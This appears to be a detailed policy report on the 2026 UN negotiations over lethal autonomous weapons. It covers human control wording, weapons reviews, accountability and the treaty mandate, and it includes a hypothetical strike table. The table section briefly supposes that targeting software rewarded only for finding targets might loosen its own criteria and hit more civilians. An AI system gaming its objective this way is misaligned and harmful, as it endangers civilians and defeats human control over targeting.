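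Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control in September 2025, according to 한겨레21. Human judgement means deciding the questions the law asks, such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether feasible precautions have been taken. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. It includes setting the area, duration and target characteristics in advance. A soldier who sees a school bus on a screen but cannot abort the attack lacks control, while one who can abort but has no view of the target lacks the information needed for judgement.

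In the December phrase, "human" describes both nouns, but in the adopted phrase it clearly describes only the second. Portugal, Pakistan and others who wanted the old order worried that "control" could then mean control by the machine alone. For example, software that keeps a drone inside a set area controls the drone in a sense.

That reading is possible but strained. Human Rights Watch, which criticised the late changes, summarised the adopted text as requiring "human control and judgment", as though the order made no difference. In den Bosch had asked delegates to read the requirement together with the paragraphs before and after it, and a chain of command consists of people. But the group also cut back the measures that would have settled the meaning. With fewer of them left, more depends on the general phrase, and it matters more that "control" no longer has its own adjective.

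The term "context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped by June, because 한겨레21's account of the June draft and the ICRC's account of the July draft both have only "human judgement and control". Its loss could help or harm civilians. A gun defending a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a market, and the term allowed for that difference. But it also gave a government with lax practices an easy excuse, since the government could always say that the context required no more.

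Supporters of a strong text gained a reference to control that the United States and Israel did not block, although the American delegation had rejected the words "human control" in March.

As a result, the wording is ambiguous, and Türkiye made use of this. Its delegate said in her statement on 4 September that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The December wording did not require such control either, so her second point does not weaken the text. Her first point matters more, because governments that agree with it can treat the whole requirement as a reminder of existing law.

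The legal difference between the phrases is probably small, but the political difference is larger, because governments that want "human control" will have to win back a phrase that was in the June draft in any later negotiation. The ICRC has not adopted the new formula. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November Review Conference, called on states to preserve "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase than either version.

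### A strike in numbers

On four mornings of the final session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran workshops for delegates on applying IHL to realistic scenarios, according to UNODA (2026). A much simpler hypothetical case can show which of the control measures protect civilians, and how.

Suppose a commander releases a group of linked loitering munitions over a rural district for two hours to destroy military vehicles. The group has enough munitions to attack every vehicle its software flags. It encounters 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles at a steady rate, and the software checks each one once. The software flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones, and every attack destroys its target.

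On average, the munitions would hit 9.5 of the 10 military vehicles (10 × 0.95) and 5 of the 500 civilian ones (500 × 0.01). About one strike in three (5 out of 14.5) would hit a civilian vehicle, despite the low error rate, because there are fifty civilian vehicles for every military one. The software would still classify almost 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. The chance that the munitions would hit no civilian vehicles is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 per cent.

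If a single munition attacks the first vehicle it flags, the chance that the vehicle is civilian is still about one in three.

The adopted prohibitions do not settle whether the commander may launch, because the commander is not aiming at civilians and a weapon that finds nearly all its targets is hard to call inherently indiscriminate. The commander can anticipate about five errors, so even under the deleted ban the answer would have depended on whether anyone had limited them as IHL requires.

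The remaining rules are precautions and proportionality. A commander who knows these figures must do what is feasible to reduce the errors, and would struggle to justify destroying five family cars if a smaller search area would have spared four of them. The chain of command matters because it ensures that a person sees the estimate and has to answer for the decision, although it does not change the figures by itself.

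The next table changes one condition at a time. The new error rates are also invented, but they are based on the idea that some targets are easier to recognise than others.

| Measure | Changed condition | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting case | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| Target type | Only tanks, which make up 4 of the 10; false flags fall to 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
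| Duration | One hour instead of two | 4.75 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Area | Smaller area with 8 military and 100 civilian vehicles | 7.6 | 1 | 12% |
| Number of engagements | Stop after five strikes | 3.3 | 1.7 | 34% |
| Deactivation | Operator stops the search after one hour | 4.75 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Military by nature | Leave out 3 civilian lorries that the army has taken over; false flags fall to 0.2% | 6.7 | 1 | 13% |
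| No rule on mission parameters | Software loosens its own criteria and flags 3% of civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 15 | 61% |

Limits on area and target type help most, because they reduce the number of civilian vehicles the munitions can mistake for a target, or the risk of mistaking them. If both limits apply and all four tanks are inside the smaller area, the munitions can be expected to hit 3.8 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, or an average of one civilian vehicle in ten such operations.

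In this case, a shorter search reduces the harm and the military gain by the same proportion, so the civilian share of the vehicles hit stays the same. A shorter search would protect civilians more if the military vehicles were parked and the munitions could survey the whole district in half an hour. They would find all their targets in that time, and searching longer would only bring more civilian traffic past their sensors. If the search stopped after 30 minutes, the munitions would hit 9.5 military vehicles and about 1.3 civilian ones.

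A cap on engagements is mainly valuable when the estimates are wrong, although it looks weak in the table. 한겨레21 gives the example of software that has learned to attack snow-covered military lorries and then attacks a civilian lorry under a white sheet. Suppose snow raises the false-flag rate from 1 to 10 per cent without anyone noticing. The munitions would then destroy about 50 civilian vehicles, but with a cap of five strikes they would destroy about four, and the commander could look at the wreckage before sending more. The other limits depend much more on the commander estimating the risk correctly. Deleting the cap is therefore one of the more serious losses in the text, although a commander can achieve much the same by launching fewer munitions.

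The figures for deactivation hold only if somebody notices the errors within an hour and still has a working radio link. Automatic self-destruction after two hours would prevent the two or three errors that a third hour of searching would add, but none of the five expected errors.

The ICRC's bus example shows why it helps to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. Software that has to find requisitioned lorries must accept as targets vehicles that look exactly like civilian lorries. If it can ignore requisitioned lorries, it will mistake fewer farmers' lorries for targets.

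Letting the software change its own criteria produces the worst result in the table. Loosening them could add at most half a military vehicle to the total but adds ten civilian ones. A system rewarded only for finding targets might well loosen its criteria anyway.

The table leaves out one remedy, having a person check every proposed strike, because the text does not require it. If that person rejected 80 per cent of the false flags and 5 per cent of the correct ones, the munitions would hit about nine military vehicles and one civilian one. But a group of munitions that needs a person's approval before each strike is no longer a LAWS.

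### The missing ban on machines that target people

The hypothetical strike targets vehicles. The adopted text would apply the same conditions if the munitions targeted people, and the ICRC considers this one of the text's main defects.

The ICRC has long asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate would have come close to the first. Neither the December draft nor the July draft included the second, and in August the ICRC proposed a paragraph that would have prohibited the development and use of LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

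Such a ban would still allow a munition to attack a tank with its crew inside, because the munition would be searching for the tank, but it would not allow a drone to search for human figures carrying rifles.

A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to go on fighting is no longer a lawful target. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that legal compliance is especially difficult in attacks on people because their status can change rapidly before a strike. The August working paper goes further, saying it is difficult to imagine realistic combat situations in which autonomous weapons used against people would not create a significant risk of violations. The weapons might kill soldiers who were trying to surrender, which could breach the old rule that an army must not refuse quarter.

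Better image recognition would solve only part of this. It might stop a machine from mistaking an umbrella or a crutch for a rifle, an error that 한겨레21 warns of. But the machine still might not be able to tell whether a man lying beside his rifle was unconscious, hiding or taking aim. People get this wrong too, but they can shout a warning or wait.

The ICRC also argues that autonomous weapons could spread beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might get them too, and the ICRC notes that the weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to build.

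There is also a moral argument that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Global Issues reports that Guterres and the ICRC's president, in their 2023 appeal, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross.

Russia wants no new prohibitions and would let each state decide the forms of human control. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate also argued at the September preparatory meeting that LAWS have big advantages and can reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. Türkiye takes a somewhat similar position in its statement of 4 September, which treats the text as a technical reference that does not change states' obligations.

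There is a reasonable case for some national discretion, because armies differ in equipment, training and terrain, and a rule suited to a navy may be useless to mountain troops. The ICRC's claim about realistic combat situations can also be challenged. A government might describe a sentry gun that fires on anyone who crosses a fenced and mined border strip during an invasion, with no civilians for kilometres around. The risk to civilians there would be low.

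But the sentry gun would still have to recognise surrender, and letting each state choose its own form of control does not explain how it could. If a machine cannot do it, a person has to be able to intervene in time, whatever the state's doctrine. Accepting this requirement means accepting a minimum standard for all states. A government that does not accept it is asking others to trust a way of handling surrender that it has not described.

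The landmine precedent supports the ICRC's position on substance. As the ICRC recalls, states first tried restrictions and precautions on mines and later banned anti-personnel mines entirely. The precedent is not very encouraging on procedure, because states agreed that ban outside the CCW and without the major military powers.

The ICRC supported negotiations even without the new prohibition. In August it called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for them and treated the prohibition as something to add later. But it had also named elements that the group had to preserve, and the adopted text lacks several of them, including the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and some of the detail on human control. Morales (2026) summed up the result in the headline of a report for the Spanish newspaper Público, *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("Killer robots without red lines").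 That is a little unfair, because the text still contains prohibitions, though the remaining ones were already part of IHL.

The ICRC returned to the subject after the Review Conference. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, calls on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

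## Reviewing weapons, assigning responsibility and judging what the text binds states to do

A commander who limits the area and duration of a weapon's search still depends on work done months or years earlier by the engineers who chose the training images, the testers who picked the terrain and the lawyers who approved the purchase. The adopted text has one group of paragraphs on this work and another on responsibility after an attack, which correspond respectively to Boxes IV and V of the December 2025 draft.

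### From legal review to training

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The duty binds the roughly 175 parties to the protocol, including China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. India, Israel, Pakistan, Türkiye and the United States belong to the CCW but not to the protocol.

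Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges those five to review their weapons anyway. Membership in the protocol does not reliably show whether a state conducts effective reviews. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. The United States, for example, has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

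The December draft by the GGE on LAWS listed legal reviews among the steps that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". The placement was odd because Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out. By the final session the verb was "must", but a qualifier limited the duty to each state's existing obligations, so states that previously had no duty to review their weapons gained none. The United Kingdom saw more value in the next sentence, which encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily. The December version let states withhold information for national security or commercial secrecy, so they would probably share their methods but not their findings.

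A LAWS is harder to review than a rifle because its effects depend more on where and when soldiers use it. Mexico's delegate wanted reviews to identify the conditions under which a LAWS would comply with IHL. A useful review would therefore list those conditions, such as open country and daylight, instead of simply approving the weapon.

The software may also change after the lawyers have approved it. The December draft provided for a fresh review of modifications with "a significant impact" on how a LAWS identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Delegates debated the adjective at length. Stop Killer Robots wanted to drop "significant" because a lax government could use it to avoid a review. The August version used "substantial", which Belgium and Mexico disliked. The United Kingdom proposed "material", the term that weapons reviewers already use, and In den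 Bosch adopted it throughout the text on 3 September.

Some delegations wanted to delete the provision because they thought it repeated the general duty to review weapons. Ukraine's delegate replied that one rule covers new weapons and the other covers changes to existing ones. Ukraine was right to insist on the distinction, because an update that helps a munition find tanks in fog could also make it worse at recognising ambulances. But the provision covers only "material" changes, and the weapon's owner still decides which updates meet that description.

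Testing is part of a broader requirement that people understand what a LAWS can and cannot do. According to the ICRC's summary, the July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The August suggestions omitted both adjectives. Australia and Mexico wanted "realistic" back, and Utrecht University's delegation warned that without "variable" an army could test in a few environments unrelated to where it would fight. In den Bosch did not mention restoring either word when he explained his changes on 3 September.

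He also announced a change to the earlier wording about ensuring that people understood the weapon's use and effects. According to the United Nations transcript, he thought understanding was "difficult to ensure", so states now had to ensure only that the use and effects "can be understood". A state could meet that requirement by providing a clear manual, even if nobody read it. The December draft partly filled this gap by calling for guidance, training and instructions for operators and everyone in the chain of command.

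The July draft also required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. As the United Kingdom's delegate explained, engineers call a system traceable if they can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind its outputs. Traceability in this sense has little to do with tracing an attack back to an official. Other delegations objected that none of the four was an agreed term in IHL. In den Bosch tried to keep the paragraph by adding explanations of what the terms meant in this context, but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to any of them.

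Utrecht's delegation had prepared a fallback on 2 September by arguing that other paragraphs already contained most of the substance. This argument holds up fairly well for explainability, since people must still be able to understand the weapon's effects. It holds up less well for predictability, because the group also deleted Utrecht's main example, the ban on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate.

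The last measures before deployment concern two kinds of bias. Data bias arises when the training material differs from the conditions in which the machine is used, so software trained on photographs of one army's lorries may make more mistakes with another's. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. Under the December draft, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible" both kinds. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", because it regards reducing bias as one of the precautions in attack, which are "a duty, not an option". Automation bias is probably harder to reduce, because operators check a machine less closely when it is usually right, so better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch.

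### After an incident

The paragraphs on responsibility begin with the principle, which no delegation seriously disputes, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the December wording, states, parties to a conflict and individuals therefore remain responsible for their decisions. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating LAWS within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In a statement on Box V, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that such chains must always be human and that accountability means little unless people control the weapon.

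The December draft also required states to "take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations". That wording closely follows the CCW's amended protocol on mines, where it is binding. The draft further required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to take appropriate action.

"Internal" means that the armed forces or another part of the same government investigate and report up their own hierarchy, not to the UN or the victims. Peru could have accepted the sentence without that word. Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law and do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. On 3 September, In den Bosch instead cut the paragraph down to what he considered its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

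Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security made the most practical suggestion, that states "should retain records such as operational logs" so that investigators could reconstruct how a LAWS had functioned. This would have given traceability a clear purpose, but the adopted text doesn't include the word "traceability" or, apparently, the idea.

### One wrongful strike, step by step

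Suppose that during the harvest an army releases a loitering munition over farmland to search for armoured vehicles. At dusk the munition destroys a combine harvester and kills three farm workers.

Lawyers had approved the munition eight months earlier, based on tests in spring, when there were no harvesters in the fields. The manufacturer then supplied an update that made the software better at finding camouflaged tanks. A procurement official classified the update as minor, so nobody reviewed the munition again. An army test engineer noticed that the new version confused large farm machines with armour when the sun was low, but the engineer's report never reached the brigade. The training course covered the controls but not this weakness. On the evening of the attack, the commander had seen dozens of correct results from the munition and released it without narrowing the search area.

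The army as an institution knew about the problem and could have avoided it by attacking at noon, so there is a strong case that the state breached its duty to take feasible precautions. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever office made the mistake, and may owe compensation. But the families would have trouble collecting it, because courts in other countries usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armies do in war.

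It is much harder to hold individuals responsible. The lawyers assessed the version they had. The official broke the rule on fresh reviews only if the update was "material", and it was the official who decided that it was not. The engineer reported the fault, but the commander did not know about it. War crimes generally require intent or, before some courts, recklessness, and either would be hard to prove against any of these people. The manufacturer's programmers are even further removed from the events. IHLYI, a group that spoke as an observer on 2 September, asked delegates to consider the responsibility of individuals in the private sector too, including those who design, program and support LAWS.

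Investigators could still connect the failures if they had the evidence, but the munition destroyed itself along with its logs, and the manufacturer treats its software as a trade secret. The investigators have only a crater, the launch order and statements from people who each did roughly what their job required, so they may well conclude that the cause was a technical error.

Two modest rules would help. One is Utrecht's proposal on logs, with the munition transmitting its data before impact. The other would name an official who signs off every update and must tell units in the field about known weaknesses. A military chain of command may not include the procurement official or the test engineer, though both made or knew of something that contributed to the deaths. The United Kingdom's delegate made a similar point on 1 September, warning against focusing "too narrowly" on responsibility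 at a single point in the life cycle, according to the UN transcript. The adopted text is weak here because, according to Human Rights Watch, it no longer refers to design and development.

### "Must", "should" and existing law

None of these provisions binds a state by itself, because they are conclusions in an expert group's report that no government has signed or ratified. Delegates still argued over the verbs, because each verb implies something about where a duty comes from. Since some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall", the text uses "must" for an obligation that states already have under a treaty or customary law, and "should" for a recommendation. A government that ignores a "must" paragraph may well break the existing treaty or customary law that the paragraph reflects.

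The table sorts the main provisions. The verbs come from the December 2025 draft, with one known change.

| Provision | Verb | Does existing law already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of inherently unlawful LAWS | "is prohibited" | Yes |
| Human judgement and control | "is needed" | Disputed |
| Specific measures of control | "should" | Yes according to the ICRC, no according to Canada |
| Legal review of new LAWS | "should", then "must" by September 2026 | Yes for parties to Additional Protocol I, disputed for others |
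| Review of modified LAWS | "should", then "must" by September 2026 | Probably, if the change is big enough to make the weapon new |
| Testing | "should" | Not expressly, but a review without tests is worth little |
| Training | "should" | In part, since states must teach IHL to their forces |
| Measures against bias | "should" | Not expressly, though Ukraine derives them from the rule on precautions |
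| Individual accountability | "must" | Yes for war crimes |
| Suppressing violations | "must" | Yes |
| Investigating incidents | "must" | Yes for suspected war crimes, less clearly for other incidents |

In the draft text, states were willing to write "must" about duties they already had, but used "should" for nearly everything that might place new demands on them.

Delegations disagree about whether the control measures are legally required. On 1 September the ICRC's delegate told the group that every measure was required, even if the details varied from case to case, and that the list reflected what armed forces already do. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as "existing or cumulative obligations". Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "inter alia" and "can limit" in the August suggestions would make safeguards optional. Canada seems to have the better reading of current law.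 Commanders must limit the effects of an attack, but no existing rule requires them to limit time, area and target type all at once. As policy, the ICRC's position is more convincing, since a government that can pick one measure from the list will tend to pick the least demanding.

### Türkiye's statement of 4 September

Türkiye's delegate gave the most detailed public account of what a government thought it was accepting. Her country was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the set of elements neither creates new legal obligations nor alters or expands existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript. She asked for her statement to be included in the record and posted on the convention's website, and In den Bosch agreed.

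She then turned to the word "must", citing paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples. Judging by the order of the previous day's draft, these include prohibitions, a condition for using LAWS, the rule on legal reviews and provisions on responsibility. In Türkiye's view, they reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only "to the extent of that state's own obligations". She mentioned in particular states that, like Türkiye, are not party to Additional Protocol I. Each state would therefore conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations, which for Türkiye do not include Article 36.

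The statement also dealt with customary law, which can bind states that never joined a treaty. Custom develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A government that accepts the words "states must review" without comment gives lawyers some evidence of that belief. Türkiye's delegate therefore added that her country was willing to join consensus on the text only as "a technical reference" and was not acknowledging any settled customary rule. Ukraine accepted the same paragraph, but two days earlier its delegate had called weapons reviews "an emerging standard of international law" and hoped the text would help to develop it.

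She began by calling the elements "a solid basis for carrying this work forward", but later recalled Türkiye's long-held position that the talks should not lead to a binding treaty or supply the basis for one. The two remarks are compatible only if the future work does not lead to a treaty.

Finally, she said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Türkiye has an obvious interest in this as a major exporter of armed drones. But investigators of an attack like the one on the harvester would most need the source code and training data.

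When she finished, In den Bosch asked whether anyone else wanted to speak, and nobody did. That silence does not make her statement the agreed interpretation, but the drafting history supports her reading of "must". The day before, the chair had reworded the paragraphs on legal reviews, investigations and the suppression of violations because national obligations vary. Her position on a treaty has less support. France's delegate agreed that the text was not a treaty but described it as a compilation of elements that "could constitute an instrument going forward".

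### The two recommendations

Türkiye also called the qualifiers in the report's recommendations "essential for us to join consensus". The wording of the two recommendations in the United Nations transcript shows that nearly every phrase protects someone's position.

The first recommendation is that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" the set of elements. The summary of the 3 September draft by In den Bosch had only "endorse", so the softening words "consider and" may have been added in the last two days. The recommendation also repeats the 2023 mandate's phrase "without prejudging its nature".

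Endorsement would also be "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the adopted paragraphs would not be final. Austria could use this qualifier to bring back the deleted prohibitions, and Russia could use it to argue that the work should end without new rules. This kind of qualifier was probably the easiest to agree on because it helps both sides.

The second recommendation left the conference to settle, by consensus, the "possible modalities" of the group's future work, meaning practical arrangements such as how long the group continues and how many days it meets. That wording leaves open whether the group should negotiate or only talk. The reference to "the Group" slightly favours keeping the existing body over creating a new one. The conference, too, left the legal status of the eventual rules open, The News International reported.

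### What a non-binding text can still do

States can put the text into practice most quickly through national policy. A defence ministry can write the provisions on testing and updates into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. UNODA's programme for the March session included a briefing on procurement by SIPRI and Canada's defence department. The organisers called procurement a consequential phase because it is when armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer could, for instance, refuse to pay for software unless the supplier provides usable logs. The text will help governments that already care about these issues, but others can ignore it without legal consequences.

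The text may also support an interpretation of existing law. In 2014, in a whaling dispute between Australia and Japan, the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding recommendations may be relevant to interpreting a treaty if its members adopted them by consensus. A lawyer could use similar reasoning to argue that a proper review of a LAWS includes later changes to its software. The argument is limited because the CCW's members are not the same states as the parties to Additional Protocol I, and because Türkiye has put on record that its consent was not a statement about customary law. The text will probably be more useful as a guide to what careful governments do than as proof that a reluctant state has broken the law.

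Third, the text can serve as a first draft. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) advised states that want an instrument to build on the rolling text, whatever they think about its legal status or the forum.

The eleven non-binding guiding principles of 2019 are already a test case for all three uses. Article 36 (2019), a British organisation named after the provision on weapons reviews, complained that the first principle, on the applicability of IHL, "adds nothing". It also criticised the principles for not mentioning human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict, and the text adopted in 2026 has much the same gap.

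The principles had little visible effect on national policy. Governments have often cited them, but it is hard to name a weapon that a state cancelled or redesigned because of them. National policy may even have influenced the principles. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons required realistic testing in 2012, seven years before the principles and fourteen before the group's text. The principles also didn't bring governments closer together at first, as the group's failure in 2021 showed.

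The 2019 principles worked much better as a first draft for later texts. The December 2025 draft repeats their idea that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and it uses their phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control" word for word. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes the 2023 report's conclusion that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. Each text was more detailed than the one before it, but the process took seven years, and armed forces continued developing the weapons during that time.

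Agreed wording can also limit how far later negotiators go. The 2019 principle on weapons reviews was a minimum when it was agreed, but on 2 September 2026 the United Kingdom's delegate cited it when she asked for the new paragraph to stay closer to it.

The adopted text could have the same effect. A government that opposes a rule on predictability can now argue that the group discussed one for years and left it out. Supporters of such a rule can answer that the report does not prejudice future discussions, and that negotiators can still copy the missing paragraphs from the July draft.

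## Replacing the mandate at the November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group could not restore any of the deleted paragraphs itself, because its authority to meet ended with the session of 4 September. The 2023 mandate required it to report to the Seventh Review Conference, and it had done so. It had no further task, meeting dates or budget, and In den Bosch called himself the outgoing chair when he presented the report a few days later.

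Only the parties could supply these things, by consensus. At their November 2025 meeting, they had set the group's ten days for 2026 and approved a cost estimate, all "subject to available resources", according to the United Nations report of the meeting. Without a similar decision for 2027, delegations could have met informally, but nothing they agreed would have had any standing in the CCW.

This default suited governments that were content with existing law. They did not have to argue for ending the talks, because they could reject each proposed replacement until the conference ran out of time. But Russia also stood to lose if the group lapsed, because governments that wanted a treaty would have had less reason to keep working through the CCW. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called the CCW "the best possible platform" for the subject and said that discussing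 it in other forums would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript.

Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. That would have let delegations meet over Russia's objection, though one objection could still have stopped them from adopting anything.

### Four choices and who wanted them

The parties could let the talks lapse, continue them as a discussion, negotiate an instrument without fixing its legal form, or negotiate a protocol. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a working paper on the options, and governments had their first chance to react at the preparatory meeting. The table groups some governments by what their delegates said at that meeting.

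| Choice | The group's work after 2026 | Closest positions in September |
|---|---|---|
| Let the talks lapse | None | Nobody's first choice, though Panama saw little value in a group that repeated itself |
| Continue discussion | Exchanges on law, technology and national practice | Russia, India |
| Negotiate with the legal form open | A complete text, with its status settled later | France, Colombia |
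| Negotiate a protocol | A draft treaty | Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Panama |

Russia wanted a new mandate under which the group would "remain a forum for discussions". India asked for enough time to continue structured deliberations, and for a place where governments could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Its delegate also warned against stigmatising new technologies and against parallel sets of rules.

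Supporters of a treaty wanted to avoid another mandate for discussion alone. Austria's delegate wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil's said that merely continuing the current mandate was "not an acceptable outcome". Panama's delegate wanted to cut the meetings to five days at most if the parties renewed something like the old mandate, because Geneva's disarmament calendar was already crowded.

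In October seven of these governments made a detailed proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, divided into three sessions. The proposal listed no prohibitions of its own. Under it, the negotiators would have had to build on the September elements and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. They would have had nearly as much formal meeting time in one year as the group had had in the previous three.

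Peru proposed a slower timetable, with two years to reach a protocol. Its delegate had said in September that the mandate should be bold enough for real progress but balanced enough to win broad support. Peru's ambassador also chaired Main Committee II, which dealt with autonomous weapons and proposals for new protocols.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom took positions in the middle. France's delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work on any version that could achieve consensus. Germany's delegate hoped for deeper work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not mention its legal force. The British delegate wanted a mandate that built on the September report and kept everyone on board, and did not ask for negotiations. France and Germany, but not the United Kingdom, had joined Brazil's 2025 statement that its supporters were ready to move towards negotiations.

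The French delegate also listed subjects that the September report had left out or that needed more expert work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on systems that change their own mission parameters. The American delegate said that the group had run out of time to agree when and how states should review modifications. Delegates were still refining that rule on 3 September, so it was apparently dropped on the last night. The French list also supports the South Korean report that the rule on mission parameters was deleted.

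The United States drew a different conclusion from these gaps. In September its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Like the plan of the seven, this called for more work, but with a different aim. In November the United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, which would have taken them to 2031, when the next regular review conference is due.

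China's position was the hardest to classify. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the CCW and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, which could have meant any of the last three choices.

Singapore made the best case for patience. Its delegate accepted that many people would see a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This is true of any weapons treaty, but as an argument for delay it assumes that those states would join later. That is doubtful for at least Russia, whose delegate had just told the same meeting that his country's position was unchanged after a decade of talks.

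### The dispute over who may speak

The conference nearly failed to discuss any of this. In the week before it opened, the annual meetings on two existing protocols, which cover explosive remnants of war and mines and booby-traps, ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the Russian conditions that stalled them. Under these conditions, observers could speak only in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole segment would have to stop.

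Russia had made similar demands in November 2024, when the meeting had to continue informally. That argument was mostly about campaign groups. In 2026 the main target was the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first review conference in 1995. All 27 EU members are parties themselves, but the EU also delivers joint statements, and in recent years it has often used them to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian representative complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status".

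Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. That seems right, because under the Russian proposal any party could have silenced all observers, including the ICRC, by objecting to one speaker. Germany and other EU members argued that the conditions would take away powers that belong to the president of the meeting. The United States and Panama also objected. The United Kingdom thought that moving observers to the end of the day implied they had "nothing to add".

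The United States sided with the EU against Russia because it did not want Russia to control the speakers' list. A few days later, in a switch that is unusual for this forum, it sided with Russia against most of the EU because it opposed binding rules on its own weapons.

Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the conference's agenda at the opening session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The agenda and the rules of procedure were the third and fourth items on the provisional list that the parties had recommended a year earlier, before any item on weapons. Russia's objections to the rules then forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to a Reuters report in The News International.

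Guterres still addressed the delegates by video that day. He asked them to prevent the spread of "these merciless weapons" and to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’*, 2026).

The conference lost public meetings because of the obstruction, but delegates kept bargaining. They did not need an agreed agenda to argue over a draft in closed meetings, where most of the week's important work happened. Observers lost more than governments did, since campaigners cannot follow closed meetings or respond to what delegates say in them. Russia got part of what it wanted, though it did not win the argument over the rules.

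### What 98 states supported

Halfway through the week, the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Journalists later rounded the number up and changed what it referred to. Reuters wrote that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules "within a short timeframe". Swissinfo, the international service of Switzerland's public broadcaster, reported that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons.

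These are different positions. A government can want a binding instrument eventually but think that negotiations should wait. It can also favour the two-tier approach, which would regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only a few. The headline supports only the broadest of the three claims, that 98 states favoured a legally binding instrument.

The count was also not a vote on any particular mandate, and more specific proposals had less support. According to Løvold, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, the two-year timetable, but only about a dozen states supported finishing within one year. By September, 76 states had endorsed the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states worldwide that favour a binding instrument, some of which do not belong to the CCW. Both groups overlap with the 98 states, but each was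 counted on a different question.

Even if all 98 were parties, the other 30 would not all be opponents, because some parties have never stated a position and many small delegations do not attend. Far fewer governments openly resisted a binding instrument. Reuters named three (the United States, Russia and Israel), and India was also reluctant.

The figure is good evidence that the outcome did not reflect what most governments wanted, but weaker evidence of what they were prepared to do without the major military powers. In September South Africa had demanded a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Brazil had called the CCW the best path but warned that the goal could not wait indefinitely. Russia could reasonably conclude from such statements that most of the 98 would accept a weak mandate rather than walk out.

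### From "protocol" to "instrument"

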